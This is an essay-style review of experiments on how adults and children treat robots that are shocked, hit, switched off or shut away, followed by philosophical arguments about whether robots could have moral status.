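People asked whether it is wrong to kick a robot, or whether a robot is to blame for a death, have usually never encountered a robot in person, so their answers may not predict what they would do. Several researchers have therefore put adults in a room with a robot and asked them to give it electric shocks, smash it with a hammer or switch it off.

### Shocks, a hammer and an off switch

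The earliest of these experiments copied the psychologist Stanley Milgram's research on obedience. Milgram had participants punish a learner's mistakes with increasingly strong electric shocks. The learner was an actor who received no shocks but pretended to be in pain and eventually begged them to stop. Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Abuse*, put a robot in the learner's place. They told 20 students and employees of a Dutch technical university that the robot had a new learning algorithm that was sensitive to electricity. Participants had to add 15 volts after every shock, even if the robot refused to go on. As the voltage rose, the robot shook its arms harder and complained in a synthetic voice that the shocks were hurting it. If a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter, who stayed in the room, urged them up to three times to continue.

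Bartneck and colleagues repeated a version of Milgram's experiment in which participants were told to give electric shocks to a robot. All 20 participants went up to the maximum of 450 volts. In Milgram's version, with a person in the robot's place, only 40% did, and the average final shock was 315 volts.

In *To kill a mockingbird robot*, Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues (2007) had 25 design students spend three minutes guiding a cheap crawling robot with a flashlight. A computer then announced that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence, regardless of how the robot had behaved. The experimenter handed the student a hammer and told the student to kill the robot immediately so that it could not pass on its "genes" to the next generation. All 25 robots were damaged, and 17 had pieces broken off or worse damage.

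Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, used a gentler method and a more expressive robot, the iCat, which is 38 centimetres tall and has a movable face. Participants played the code-breaking game Mastermind with it for eight minutes. They had read before the game that they would have to switch the robot off at the end and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter gave the order over a walkie-talkie, the robot begged them not to, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial. The experimenter did not press them further, but all 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off.

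Only one of these experiments gave people an explicit choice. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, planned a week and played a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao joked and talked about its birthday with some participants and stuck to the task with others. Afterwards, a voice over the loudspeaker told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao then protested to about half of them that it was scared and asked them not to.

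| Experiment | Instruction | What the robot did | People who complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks, 2005 | Increase the voltage, even if the robot refuses | Complained of pain and asked them to stop | 20 of 20 |
| Hammer, 2007 | Kill the robot | Crawled about | 25 of 25 |
| Dial, 2007 | Switch the robot off, which erases its memory | Begged to stay on | 38 of 38 |
| Button, 2018 | Switch the robot off if you would like to | Stayed silent | 41 of 42 |
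| Button, 2018 | Switch the robot off if you would like to | Said it was scared | 30 of 43 |

### Why compliance says little about moral judgment

Bartneck and colleagues concluded from the shock experiment that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing humans, and that the media equation therefore has limits. The difference between 100% and 40% is much too large to be due to chance. But Milgram tested Americans some forty years earlier, and Bartneck's participants, who were at a technical university, may be unusually relaxed about what happens to a machine. They had also heard that the robot's learning algorithm was sensitive to electricity, so they could have seen a shock as part of how the robot learns, which would not apply to Milgram's human actor.

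Even if the difference is real, compliance doesn't show that participants thought the shocks were acceptable. Four in ten of Milgram's participants obeyed instructions to give the maximum shock to a man who seemed to be in agony, but that doesn't mean they approved of it. Bartneck and colleagues report that their participants showed compassion for the robot but always continued when the experimenter urged them to. Bartneck and Keijsers warn that the hammer experiment may also have measured obedience, not a willingness to abuse robots.

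Refusing to continue is also hard to interpret. *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) describes a virtual version of Milgram's experiment by Slater and colleagues (2006), in which the learner was a computer-generated character. Of the 23 participants who could see the character, six stopped before the highest voltage, although they knew that nobody was receiving shocks. They may have stopped only because they found the scene unpleasant, as people sometimes leave the cinema during a violent film.

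In the hammer experiment, half of the robots followed the flashlight well, and the others had one sensor turned down, so they wandered off. Students hit the "stupid" robots 9.6 times on average and the "smart" ones 3.4 times (p = .045). Bartneck and Hu speculate that the smart robots seemed more alive, which made people more reluctant to hurt them. However, a high count could be a sign of either cruelty or reluctance. The experimenter repeated the instruction until the robot stopped moving, so a student who tapped it reluctantly would have needed more hits than one who struck it once with full force. Bartneck and Hu acknowledge that a hard blow could be a "mercy kill", meant to spare the robot suffering. The number of hits also had no significant correlation with damage, measured by the number of pieces (r = −0.28).

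The students' other reactions are also hard to interpret. Some said that they didn't like killing "the poor boy" or that the robot was innocent, yet almost all the students in the few usable videos giggled or laughed toward the end. Bartneck and Hu see this as nervous laughter, which Milgram's participants also showed. The students could also have been amused, since it is fairly silly to smash a toy with a hammer at a professor's request.

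Horstmann and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence because it randomly assigned which participants heard the robot object to being switched off, and let them all decide whether to do it. Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the objection left Nao on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't. The objection therefore changed what people did, but with a sample this small, the share who would leave the robot on after hearing it could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 45%.

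Most of the 14 participants who left the robot on explained their decision in terms of its feelings or wishes. Eight said they felt sorry for it, and six said they didn't want to act against its will. One explained, "Because Nao said he does not want to be switched off". Others mentioned that they had a free choice, wondered whether the robot would go on interacting with them, or feared doing something wrong. Some gave more than one reason.

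However, they could leave Nao on without giving up money or time, or defying anyone. Someone with only slight concern for the robot could act on it, yet 70% switched Nao off just after it said it was frightened. Those who did may still have been concerned but thought that switching off a robot is harmless, more like putting it to sleep than killing it. The iCat's players had less reason to think so, because they had read that its personality would be gone forever, and all of them turned the dial. But they were under orders, unlike Nao's users, and the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show which difference mattered.

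Some of Nao's users may have felt under orders too. Horstmann and colleagues asked participants to rate whether the sentence about switching off the robot had sounded like a request (1) or a free choice (5), and the average rating was 2.92. If many participants heard a request, the experiment may understate how many people would leave a robot on when they feel free to choose.

### What hesitation measures

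Even when everyone complies, researchers can measure how long people take. Bartneck and colleagues timed the iCat's users from the order until the dial was fully off. Horstmann and colleagues timed Nao's users from the end of the announcement, or of the robot's objection, until they first tried to switch the robot off.

| Experiment | Robot | Average hesitation in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Dial, 2007 | Intelligent and agreeable | 34.5 |
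| Dial, 2007 | Intelligent and disagreeable | 15.3 |
| Dial, 2007 | Unintelligent and agreeable | 17.7 |
| Dial, 2007 | Unintelligent and disagreeable | 11.8 |
| Button, 2018 | Sociable, objects | 6.2 |
| Button, 2018 | Task-focused, objects | 14.4 |
| Button, 2018 | Sociable, silent | 5.1 |
| Button, 2018 | Task-focused, silent | 4.3 |

An intelligent iCat gave good advice in the game, and an agreeable one politely asked whether it could make a suggestion instead of insisting that it was its turn. Bartneck and colleagues conclude that both qualities made the robot seem more alive and that people therefore hesitated longer to switch it off. The effects of intelligence (p = .048) and agreeableness (p = .015) were both significant. But only eight people played with the intelligent, agreeable robot, and their times varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for their average, calculated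 from the published figures, runs from about 15 to 54 seconds. The clock also kept running while the robot begged, so anyone who politely let it finish counted as hesitating. People may well be more polite to a polite robot without thinking that it is alive or that switching it off would wrong it.

Participants hesitated more than twice as long over the Nao that had only read out tasks and recorded answers as over the one that joked with them and looked forward to its birthday. Yet they liked the sociable Nao better. If hesitation reflected moral concern, they should have hesitated longer over the sociable one.

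Horstmann and colleagues think people needed time to make sense of the task-focused robot suddenly saying it was afraid, because this clashed with the impression they had formed while it noted down activities for ten minutes. After a sociable conversation, another emotional remark would be less surprising. This explanation also fits the difference between the two experiments, because the iCat's users knew from the start that they would have to switch it off, whereas Nao's users learned only at the end that they could.

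Curiosity may also have played a part. The robot's objection slowed people who were enthusiastic about technology but had no significant effect on people with little interest in it. An enthusiast may wait to see what the robot does next. Others may wait to find out what the experimenter wants, since the robot could be malfunctioning or its protest could be the point of the experiment.

The times for Nao also leave out the 14 people who never tried to switch it off, so the averages describe the people its objection affected least. A few very long waits probably account for much of the difference, since the standard deviation for the task-focused, objecting robot was 15.4 seconds, larger than the average wait.

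A researcher could separate surprise from concern by having the task-focused robot say something equally unexpected that isn't a plea, such as that it has always wanted to see the sea. If people hesitated just as long, the delay would have little to do with the robot's supposed fear.

### Bodily responses to a robot in distress

Participants in the shock experiment felt for the robot but shocked it anyway, so people's actions can hide their feelings. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues (2013) looked for physical signs of feeling in people watching Pleo, a toy dinosaur robot. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, 40 volunteers watched clips in which the robot purred and babbled when a human was affectionate and made crying and choking noises when the human abused it. Viewers became more physiologically aroused during the torture and expressed empathy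 for the robot, according to a summary by Horstmann and colleagues.

Arousal means the body becomes more alert, with a faster heartbeat or sweatier palms, for example. It accompanies fear, anger, excitement and laughter, so it doesn't show which emotion someone feels. The viewers reported concern for Pleo, which partly identifies the emotion. But the robot choked in one kind of clip and purred in the other, and choking noises are upsetting wherever they come from. To measure how much of the arousal came from the noise, a researcher would need to show the same violence with the sound off.

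The same team then used brain scans to compare viewers' responses to clips of a woman, a robot and a box. IEEE Spectrum's *Brain Scans Show Humans Feel for Robots* describes violent clips in which experimenters strangled their targets with a rope, among other things, and the woman made sounds comparable to the robot's. The researchers had expected viewers to respond much more weakly to the robot than to the woman and were surprised at how similar the responses were. Horstmann and colleagues report that the similar activity was in limbic structures, brain regions involved in emotion.

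Viewers may still have felt differently about the robot and the woman, because the same brain regions are active in many different emotional states. Viewers also presumably knew that nobody would really strangle a woman for an experiment, whereas the torture of the toy robot could easily have been real. This may have weakened their response to the woman and so narrowed the gap between the two responses.

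Arousal and empathy are not moral judgments. A surgeon's assistant may feel faint at the first incision and still think the operation is right. Viewers who felt sorry for Pleo may have believed that someone had wronged it, but we can't tell that from their pulse. They may have pitied only the character that Pleo depicts, as Clark and Fischer's theory suggests. They also had no chance to intervene, so we don't know whether their distress would have led them to help.

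### Punishing a robot online and in person

*People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people who meet a robot hold it to account when it does wrong. A Nao robot told participants the story of the runaway train as its own experience. It said it hadn't switched the train and admitted this was wrong. It told the story with emotion to some participants and without emotion to others.

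In two online studies, participants watched the robot on video and answered its questions. The first had 108 participants in the United States. Lee and colleagues conclude that people may be willing to punish such a robot, and that this willingness has more to do with its perceived lack of feeling than with its perceived agency. In a third study, participants met the robot in a laboratory and were unwilling to blame or punish it.

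The online result fits poorly with the idea, based on the survey with Kismet, that people want to punish a being in proportion to its agency. It is also odd because punishment normally works by being unpleasant, which it can't be for a robot that feels nothing. Perhaps an unemotional confession sounds like a lack of remorse, which makes people harsher toward humans too. Or people may find it easier to approve of punishing something if they think it won't suffer. Under both explanations, people would favor more punishment for a robot that seemed to feel less, but only under the first would they be treating it as a proper target of resentment.

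Lee and colleagues are interested in what happens when a machine causes harm and no human is clearly at fault. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when no one can fairly be held responsible, and a retribution gap when no one can fairly be punished. Victims might then make the robot a scapegoat. The laboratory result is some evidence against this worry, at least for people who meet the robot and were not harmed by it.

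People were harsher on screen than in person, but the setting may not explain the difference, because different people took part online and in the laboratory. Someone sitting across from an apologetic robot may also feel that demanding its punishment would be rude or ridiculous. All three studies asked what people were willing to do, and nobody had to punish the robot, so the laboratory study measured stated judgments about a real robot rather than how people behaved toward it.

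Some evidence from people's behavior supports the same conclusion. Bartneck and Keijsers describe an experiment by Keijsers and colleagues in which participants punished a physical robot less severely than they punished its virtual replica. In that line of research, "abuse" can mean cutting a robot's power supply, which participants do during the experiment. But Bartneck and Keijsers note that researchers still disagree about whether people generally respond more strongly to physical robots than to virtual ones.

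### Human and artificial partners compared

Single experiments with 20 or 40 people can't establish how much better people treat one another than they treat machines. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, a preprint, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) searched for every study that directly compared how people respond to each. They found 162 and pooled the results of 146, published between 2003 and 2024, in a meta-analysis to estimate average effects. It covers 468 effect sizes for 23 kinds of response, from trust to enjoyment.

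Studies were included only if participants interacted with a single partner, either a human or a machine in the same role, and the machine did the task as well as the human. People may be less generous to a bad teammate, human or machine, so if a robot performs worse than the human, a difference in how people treat them could be a reaction to the robot's mistakes.

People behaved less prosocially toward machines, with a medium-to-large pooled effect. For example, they shared less money and adapted less to their partner's perspective in joint tasks. Their moral engagement, which includes moral acts, moral intentions and feelings of guilt, was also lower, with a small-to-medium effect. By the usual convention, a small effect is about 0.2 standard deviations, a medium one 0.5 and a large one 0.8. Zhou and colleagues ran Bayesian analyses, which weigh the evidence for a difference against that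 for no difference, and found decisive support for both effects.

In other respects, people treated machines much like humans. They relied on machines about as much in risky decisions, told them about as much about themselves and coordinated with them about as well. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people value machines as much as they value humans for their usefulness (instrumental value), but less for their own sake (intrinsic value).

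The results fit this conclusion, but some of the behaviour has a simpler explanation. Several of the studies of prosocial behaviour used the dictator game, in which a participant receives money and decides how much to give to a partner. A robot can't spend money, so a participant may keep it all for that reason alone. A better test would let people give the robot something it might benefit from, such as a repair or a longer battery life. A lack of guilt is harder to explain this way, since someone who cheats a robot and feels no guilt presumably doesn't think they have wronged it.

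The averages also cover very different machines. Zhou and colleagues counted any computer system that filled a human's role, including robots, chatbots and virtual humans, some of them secretly operated by a researcher. They also included studies in which participants only imagined the interaction. People might treat a physical robot that trembles better than a text-only chatbot, and the pooled effect would not show the difference.

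The meta-analysis didn't test whether the type of machine affected prosocial behaviour or moral engagement, because the effects varied no more between studies than expected by chance. People may treat robots and chatbots equally badly, but tests for variation between studies easily miss real differences when there are few studies. The total of 468 effect sizes doesn't settle this, because it covers all 23 kinds of response. The studies also end in 2024, so many of the machines in them were much less capable of conversation than current ones.

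### Attacks on robots in public

Laboratory participants know they are being watched. Bartneck and Keijsers point out that participants want to make a good impression, so they rarely bully a robot of their own accord. Outside the laboratory, nobody gives instructions and there may be no witnesses. In 2015, someone in Philadelphia destroyed hitchBOT, a robot that travelled by asking strangers for lifts. People kicked Robovie and blocked its way when it operated in schools, shopping malls and train stations. A drunk man assaulted a Knightscope K5 security robot in a car park in Mountain View, California.

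These attacks show that some people will hurt or obstruct a robot without an experimenter urging them on. According to Bartneck and Keijsers, such aggression is persistent, and researchers have struggled to find anything a robot can say or do to reliably stop it. This is hard to reconcile with the media equation, the theory that people treat computers and other media as they treat people, although people bully one another too.

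The attackers' moral views are much less clear. A man who hits a security robot may be drunk, or angry at the company that put it there. He may not have thought about the robot's moral status at all, just as people who smash bus shelters don't think about the moral status of a shelter. Even if he attacks it because it is a robot, the damage wouldn't show his reason. He may think that it can't feel, so that nothing he does to it matters, or he may enjoy the attack precisely because the robot reacts like a victim.

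Famous incidents are also a poor guide to how often people attack robots, because news coverage favors attacks over uneventful encounters. The hitchhiking robot hitchBOT relied on strangers for rides, so some people must have helped it before someone attacked it. Horstmann and colleagues describe a field trial by Rehm and Krogsager (2013), who placed a Nao robot in a semi-public space and observed everyone who used it. Some people were rude to the robot, but others were curious, polite or concerned about it.

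The attacks on hitchBOT, Robovie and the K5 all took place before the summer of 2020, and people may treat robots differently now that they are more common and can hold a conversation. Companies that operate robots in public could check this by counting everyone who passes a robot and recording how many attack it, ignore it or help it when it gets stuck. Interviews with people from each group could then show their reasons, such as whether those who helped thought they owed the robot anything or only wanted it out of the way.

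## Children's judgments about robots

Adults who read about a boy named Matt pushing over a robot named Drew mostly denied that the push hurt the robot. To learn whether people start out with this view or acquire it, Reinecke and colleagues also ran three experiments with a total of 415 children in the United States and Canada.

### A boy, a robot and a toy bear

In the first experiment, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard the same stories as the adults, in which Drew was a boy, a robot or a toy bear. They said whether being pushed or called a mean name hurt Drew, and if so whether it hurt "a teeny bit", "a little bit" or "a lot". They answered the same kind of question about four agency capacities (self-control, memory, communication and planning) and four experience capacities (anger, fear, hunger and happiness). The researchers scored all the answers from 0 to 3.

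| Question | Children: boy | Children: robot | Children: bear | Adults: boy | Adults: robot | Adults: bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Experience | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| How much it hurt | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Children and adults disagreed most about whether the robot can feel. Adults rated it as barely more able to feel than the bear, while children placed it between the bear and the boy. Reinecke and colleagues conclude that children think a robot and a human suffer to a similar degree. But the gap of 0.37 points in the last row only just missed significance (p = .06), so the children may well have thought the boy was hurt more.

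The two age groups were much closer on punishment. Children wanted Matt punished 0.15 points less for attacking the robot than for attacking the boy, and adults 0.37 points less. Only the adults' difference was statistically significant, which Reinecke and colleagues treat as a contrast between children and adults. But each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so the true differences could easily be the same.

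The children's ages in this experiment were too unevenly spread to trace a change during childhood. The next experiment therefore included 148 children spread more evenly between ages 5 and 10, and each child judged the boy, the robot and the bear. Reinecke and colleagues asked whether it was "okay" or "not okay" to push Drew or call him a mean name. This replaced the question about hurt, because someone can believe that a robot suffers without caring.

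Overall, the children found it slightly more acceptable to mistreat the robot than the boy, and much more acceptable to mistreat the bear. The older the children were, the more acceptable they found it to mistreat the robot compared with the boy, and the less punishment they thought the robot's attacker deserved. But these judgments changed by about as much for the bear, so the trend may have little to do with robots in particular.

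### Giving tokens away

In the last experiment, 151 children aged 5 to 10 played a dictator game with a boy, a robot, a toy bear and a rock. For each recipient, the child had four tokens to keep or give away, and could exchange the ones they kept for a prize.

The children gave significantly less to the rock than to the boy or the robot, but no other difference between recipients was reliable. Relative to what they gave the boy, older children gave less to the robot (p < .047), the bear and the rock than younger children did. There are no adult donations to compare because Reinecke and colleagues planned to run the game with adults too but did not.

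Oddly, some children gave tokens to a rock. Reinecke and colleagues point out that the children made every decision in front of an experimenter, which may have made them more generous. If so, some of the tokens they gave the robot may also have had little to do with concern for it. Older children may simply have realized sooner that a robot has no use for a prize.

### A robot in the closet

These children saw only pictures, and nobody asked them for their reasons. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) introduced 90 children (30 each aged 9, 12 and 15) to a robot in person, then interviewed each child for 50 minutes. The sessions took place in Seattle in 2007, according to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*.

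The humanoid robot Robovie chatted with each child, explained an aquarium and played a guessing game for about 15 minutes in total. Nearly all the children hugged it when it asked. A second experimenter then interrupted the robot's turn in the game and told it to go into the closet because nobody needed it anymore. Robovie objected that this was unfair and said her words hurt its feelings. As she led it away by the arm, it said it was scared of being alone in the dark.

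A hidden operator controlled everything Robovie did, because no robot could hold such a conversation by itself. The children were judging a far more capable machine than any that existed. Most did not suspect that there was an operator. At the end, the interviewer mentioned another child who thought somebody at a computer was controlling Robovie, and 81% said this child was wrong.

Just over half of the children (54%) said it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet. Almost all (98%) said this about a person in a similar situation, and none said it about a broom. The figures for Robovie were 57% at age 9, 70% at 12 and 37% at 15. The drop at 15 is probably real (p ≈ .02 for the 15-year-olds compared with all the younger children), but the rise from 9 to 12 could be chance.

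Children can object to putting a robot in a closet for reasons that have nothing to do with the robot, so Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test. A child passed only if they gave a moral reason, such as fairness or harm, and said the act would still be wrong in a country where people put robots in closets all the time. On this test, 31% of the children objected on Robovie's behalf and 74% on a person's. Half of the reasons they gave for Robovie concerned its welfare and 35% concerned fairness, compared with 55% and 10% for the person. Fairness may have come up so often because Robovie had just complained of unfairness. The study had no comparison group in which the robot didn't protest, so we can't tell how much the protest influenced the children.

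Most of the children (79%) thought it would be wrong for aliens who found Robovie on an empty Earth to crush it for recycling, but only 14% said that a person can't own Robovie, and 11% that nobody can sell it. The 15-year-olds were also more divided than their average suggests. Fourteen of the 30 belonged to a group that mostly doubted Robovie had a mind, could be a friend or deserved moral treatment, compared with 11 of the 60 younger children. Many of the other 15-year-olds were as concerned about Robovie as the younger children were.

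### A robot hit with a book

*Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot* (Shen, 2015) used a robot that ran without a hidden operator. Sixty children, half aged 8 or 9 and half aged 14 or 15, spent about eight minutes with Momo, a small shop-bought robot with an iPhone for a face. Momo could tell a joke and dance but often misunderstood questions. Shen's assistant, posing as a visitor, asked it "How are you?" five times, got the wrong answer each time and hit it on the head with a book. Momo looked dazed and said it had lost some of its memory. Another 60 children saw the same thing happen to the iPhone alone, with the same face and voice.

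The table shows how many children said hitting was not all right and how many also passed a strict test like the one in the closet study. The figures for the pet and the ordinary phone come from the children who met the robot.

| Target | Not all right, ages 8–9 | Not all right, ages 14–15 | Passed strict test, ages 8–9 | Passed strict test, ages 14–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 100% | 90% | 93% | 43% |
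| Face on an iPhone | 100% | 57% | 47% | 17% |
| Pet animal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary phone | 70% | 47% | 3% | 0% |

Nearly all the teenagers who met the robot disapproved of the blow, but fewer than half objected for the robot's sake. Many of the others were concerned about people, especially the owner, who would have to put up with the damage. If Shen had asked only whether the blow was all right, the two age groups would have looked almost the same. Reinecke and colleagues asked only that kind of question, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether the children who said "not okay" thought the robot mattered for its own sake.

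Younger and older children also gave different reasons. Among those who passed the strict test for the robot, 79% of the younger children mentioned its welfare and 7% mentioned fairness, compared with 23% and 38% of the older children. Some children in both groups argued that the robot has emotions because somebody programmed them into it. One 14-year-old said of robots that even if "this code is making them feel sad, then they are still sad".

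### Whether the children were pretending

Children who say that a robot is scared of the dark may be playing along, as they would with a puppet. Clark raised this objection in 2008, and he and Fischer later argued that social robots depict characters. Kahn and colleagues reply that the children stuck to their views through a long interview, in which the interviewer pressed them to explain their answers.

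They also cite a study by Severson (2010), who asked children directly whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel. In their summary, the answers showed that children were pretending about a stuffed dog but not about the robot. Shen instead reports that pretence accounted for little of what the children attributed to anything, including the stuffed dog, to which they attributed very little anyway. Severson concluded that her method had probably not led the children to pretend, and that their answers about the robot reflected what they believed. On either account, the study counts against the objection, although it relies on children being able to tell an interviewer when they are pretending.

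The younger children told Reinecke and colleagues that a push or an insult hurt the toy bear quite a lot, so pretence could still explain some of their answers. Pretence is less likely to explain the answers about Momo. Almost no child made a moral objection on behalf of an ordinary phone, so the children were not willing to invent feelings for just any object an adult asked about.

### Why older children show less concern

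Children may become less concerned about robots because they learn that robots can't feel, or because they come to think that feeling is what matters morally. In the second case, a five-year-old might believe that a robot feels nothing but still think pushing it is wrong, while a ten-year-old with the same belief might see nothing wrong.

There is good evidence that children's beliefs about robots change with age. In the token experiment, older children attributed less experience to the robot, and this decline was steeper than for the bear or the rock. Ratings of the robot's agency fell less than ratings of the bear's or the rock's. Children thus seem to move toward the adult view that robots can think but not feel. In the closet study, 67% of the 9-year-olds, 70% of the 12-year-olds and 43% of the 15-year-olds said that Robovie had feelings. Their objections to putting Robovie in the closet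 followed almost the same pattern.

Children probably don't learn this from using robots. Parents in Shen's study reported how much experience their children had with robots, smartphones and computers. None of it predicted whether the children objected to the blow, and none of it explained the age difference. The older children had no more experience with robots than the younger ones. The older children may have learned it from school, films or conversation, or become better at reasoning about what a program can do.

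There is less evidence that children tie moral concern more closely to feeling as they get older. When Reinecke and colleagues asked whether mistreatment was okay, children's answers were more closely related to how much experience they attributed to Drew than to how much agency. In the token experiment, experience and agency predicted donations about equally well. Neither result shows that the link with experience strengthens with age. Shen's 8- and 9-year-olds already appealed mostly to the robot's feelings, and did so more often than the teenagers, which suggests that the link exists early. The link is weak for punishment even in adulthood, since adults wanted Matt punished for attacking a robot that they thought felt almost nothing.

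Reinecke and colleagues could test the two explanations with the answers they already have, by comparing older and younger children who attribute the same amount of experience to the robot. If children only learn what robots are, the two age groups should judge pushing the robot the same way. If feeling comes to matter more with age, then among children who think the robot feels nothing, the older ones should find pushing it more acceptable. The paper doesn't report this analysis.

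Shen also suggests that teenagers may be better than younger children at considering what is being hit, even when the blow is vivid, or that Momo may have been too crude to engage them. These explanations can't fully account for the trend, because it also appears with still pictures, where nothing vivid happens, and with Robovie, a sophisticated robot.

### Age or year of birth

None of these researchers followed the same children as they grew up. The 15-year-olds who met Robovie in 2007 were born around 1992, and the 9-year-olds around 1998. The younger children may have been more concerned because they grew up with different technology, in which case they might stay that way. Shen reports that 12% of the adults in Severson's study morally objected to hitting the robot dinosaur, compared with 52% of the 10-year-olds. But Severson noted that children who grow up with such robots may keep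 their view of the robots into adulthood.

Repeating the closet study today would help show whether concern depends on age or year of birth, because its 15-year-olds would have been born around 2011. If concern depends on age, about 37% of them should object, as in 2007. If it depends on year of birth and later generations are more concerned, they should object at least as often as the 9-year-olds did then. Kahn and colleagues could also interview their original participants again, the youngest of whom are now in their late twenties.

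Neither testing today's teenagers nor retesting the original participants would be enough alone. Teenagers today have talked to chatbots, so a change since 2007 could be due to recent events that affected people of every age. The original participants have lived through the same events while growing older. Since a person's age is the current year minus their year of birth, statistics can't fully separate the effects of age, birth year and recent events without further assumptions. Researchers would need to test several age groups repeatedly over many years. They would also need to use a robot similar to the old Robovie, with a hidden operator, because with a newer robot they couldn't tell whether a difference in judgments came from the children or the robot.

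## Whether a robot could be owed consideration for its own sake

Many of the children who objected to the treatment of Robovie or Momo appealed to the robot's feelings, and one 14-year-old thought that a robot whose code makes it sad really is sad. If that is right, someone who hits such a robot may well wrong it; otherwise, the children were worrying about a machine that nobody could hurt. On the usual philosophical view, surveys can't settle whether a robot has moral status, because that doesn't depend on what people think, though some philosophers believe it does.

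### The argument from sentience

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. The argument that moral status depends on it is short:

1. We can owe a being something for its own sake only if things can go well or badly for that being.
2. Things can go well or badly for a being only if it can feel.
3. Therefore, we can owe a robot something for its own sake only if it can feel.

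Peter Singer made a similar argument famous in his defence of animals. Being kicked matters to a mouse but not to a stone. The argument doesn't exclude robots in advance, because its premises don't refer to a biological body or a species.

The premise about feeling is the easier one to doubt. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, describes other accounts of what is good for a being, such as getting what it wants or flourishing as the kind of thing it is. A robot that feels nothing might still have goals, and locking it in a cupboard would frustrate them. But a thermostat has a goal in the same thin sense, and opening a window doesn't wrong it. Anyone who thinks a robot's goals matter has to explain how they differ from a thermostat's. The obvious answer is that the robot minds when it fails, but minding requires feeling. Sætra holds that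 robots don't yet own their actions, so what they say and do doesn't express preferences of their own.

Even if the argument is sound, we still have to find out whether a given robot feels, and nobody can observe another being's feelings. This problem of other minds arises for people too. *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (Smids, 2020) describes the usual solution, which is to look for the best explanation of what we see. A woman knows from experience that pain makes her cry out and pull away. If a dog yelps at a blow, shrinks back and later avoids the man who hit it, she can conclude that the best explanation is that the dog felt something similar. Biology supports her conclusion, because dogs and humans share ancestors and have similar nerves and brains.

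Smids cites a comparison by Sebo (2018) between a lobster and a robot lobster that functions identically. We may be unsure whether either one feels, but we should be less confident about the robot, because it shares no evolutionary history with us. Smids also describes robots that Warwick built with living brains. Warwick grew neurons from a rat foetus into an electrically active network and connected it to a robot. He speculates about whether a similar network with as many neurons as a human brain, about 100 billion, could be conscious. He has some reason to wonder, because we know that biological brains can produce consciousness but don't know whether silicon can.

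We can't rule out that silicon could produce feeling. Smids concludes that a robot dog is almost certainly not sentient, partly because nobody has any idea how to design a robot that feels pain. But feeling can arise without anyone designing it, as it did when animals evolved. An engineer might likewise produce it by accident while trying to build a robot that learns quickly from damage. The possibility is remote for a toy dog with a recorded yelp, but harder to dismiss for a machine whose builders don't fully understand how it works.

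A defender of the argument can reply that people often have to act without knowing whether a being deserves concern. Danaher reports in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* that several philosophers would rather include too many beings than too few, because leaving out one that deserves concern is worse than including one that doesn't. Neely (2014) applies this to robots. Smids objects that including robots can also do harm. People may give a robot time and energy that other people need more, or even risk their lives to save it.

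Whether a small chance that a robot can feel is reason enough to spare it from harm depends on what is at stake. Sparing it is worthwhile if the harm it would suffer, multiplied by the probability that it can feel, is greater than what people lose by sparing it. Suppose someone puts that probability at 1 in 1,000. They lose almost nothing by not kicking a robot for fun, so even this small chance is reason enough to refrain. If they rescue the robot from a fire instead of a person, the person dies, so this choice would make sense only if the robot's loss were more than a thousand times as bad as the person's death.

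Nobody has a principled way to arrive at 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion. Caution also requires some idea of what would hurt the robot. If a robot screams because a sensor triggers a recording, we have no reason to expect any feelings it has to coincide with the scream.

### Danaher's ethical behaviourism

Danaher thinks we can avoid much of this difficulty. Whatever we believe about the inner lives of other beings, he argues, we ultimately infer from their behaviour, so behaviour should be enough for robots too. He calls this view ethical behaviourism. His argument is:

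1. If a robot behaves roughly like a being that people widely agree has significant moral status, it is right to give the robot the same status.
2. Robots can behave roughly like such beings.
3. Therefore, it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

Danaher uses "significant" to mean that nobody may harm the being without an overriding moral justification. People might have a duty not to damage a robot, erase its memories or switch it off, depending on which being it resembles. If Nao had qualified, the people who switched it off while it pleaded would have needed a better reason than being told over a loudspeaker that they could.

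Danaher's view concerns how we can know that a robot has moral status. He allows that moral status may ultimately depend on sentience, but argues that we can detect sentience only through behaviour. He considers the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that looks and acts like a human but has no experiences. He says we should treat it like anyone else, because we could never detect the difference.

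Danaher thinks a robot should have to behave consistently to earn moral status, so a single convincing scream isn't enough. We apply the same test to people. You have reason to think a friend who complains of a sore leg is faking if you see him jumping up and down the next day, but not if he limps everywhere and complains to everyone. But anyone who accepts certain behaviour as proof of pain in a dog must either accept it in a robot or stop relying on it for dogs. If they rely on something else instead, it will be another observable pattern, which a robot might also show.

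Smids asks us to imagine a robot dog that behaves like a real one but is still recognisable as a robot. It wags its tail when it sees its owner, and if someone kicks it, it screams and runs away. The best explanation for a real dog's scream is that the dog feels pain, but a better explanation for the robot's is that its makers designed it to scream. The same behaviour is therefore much weaker evidence of feeling in the robot.

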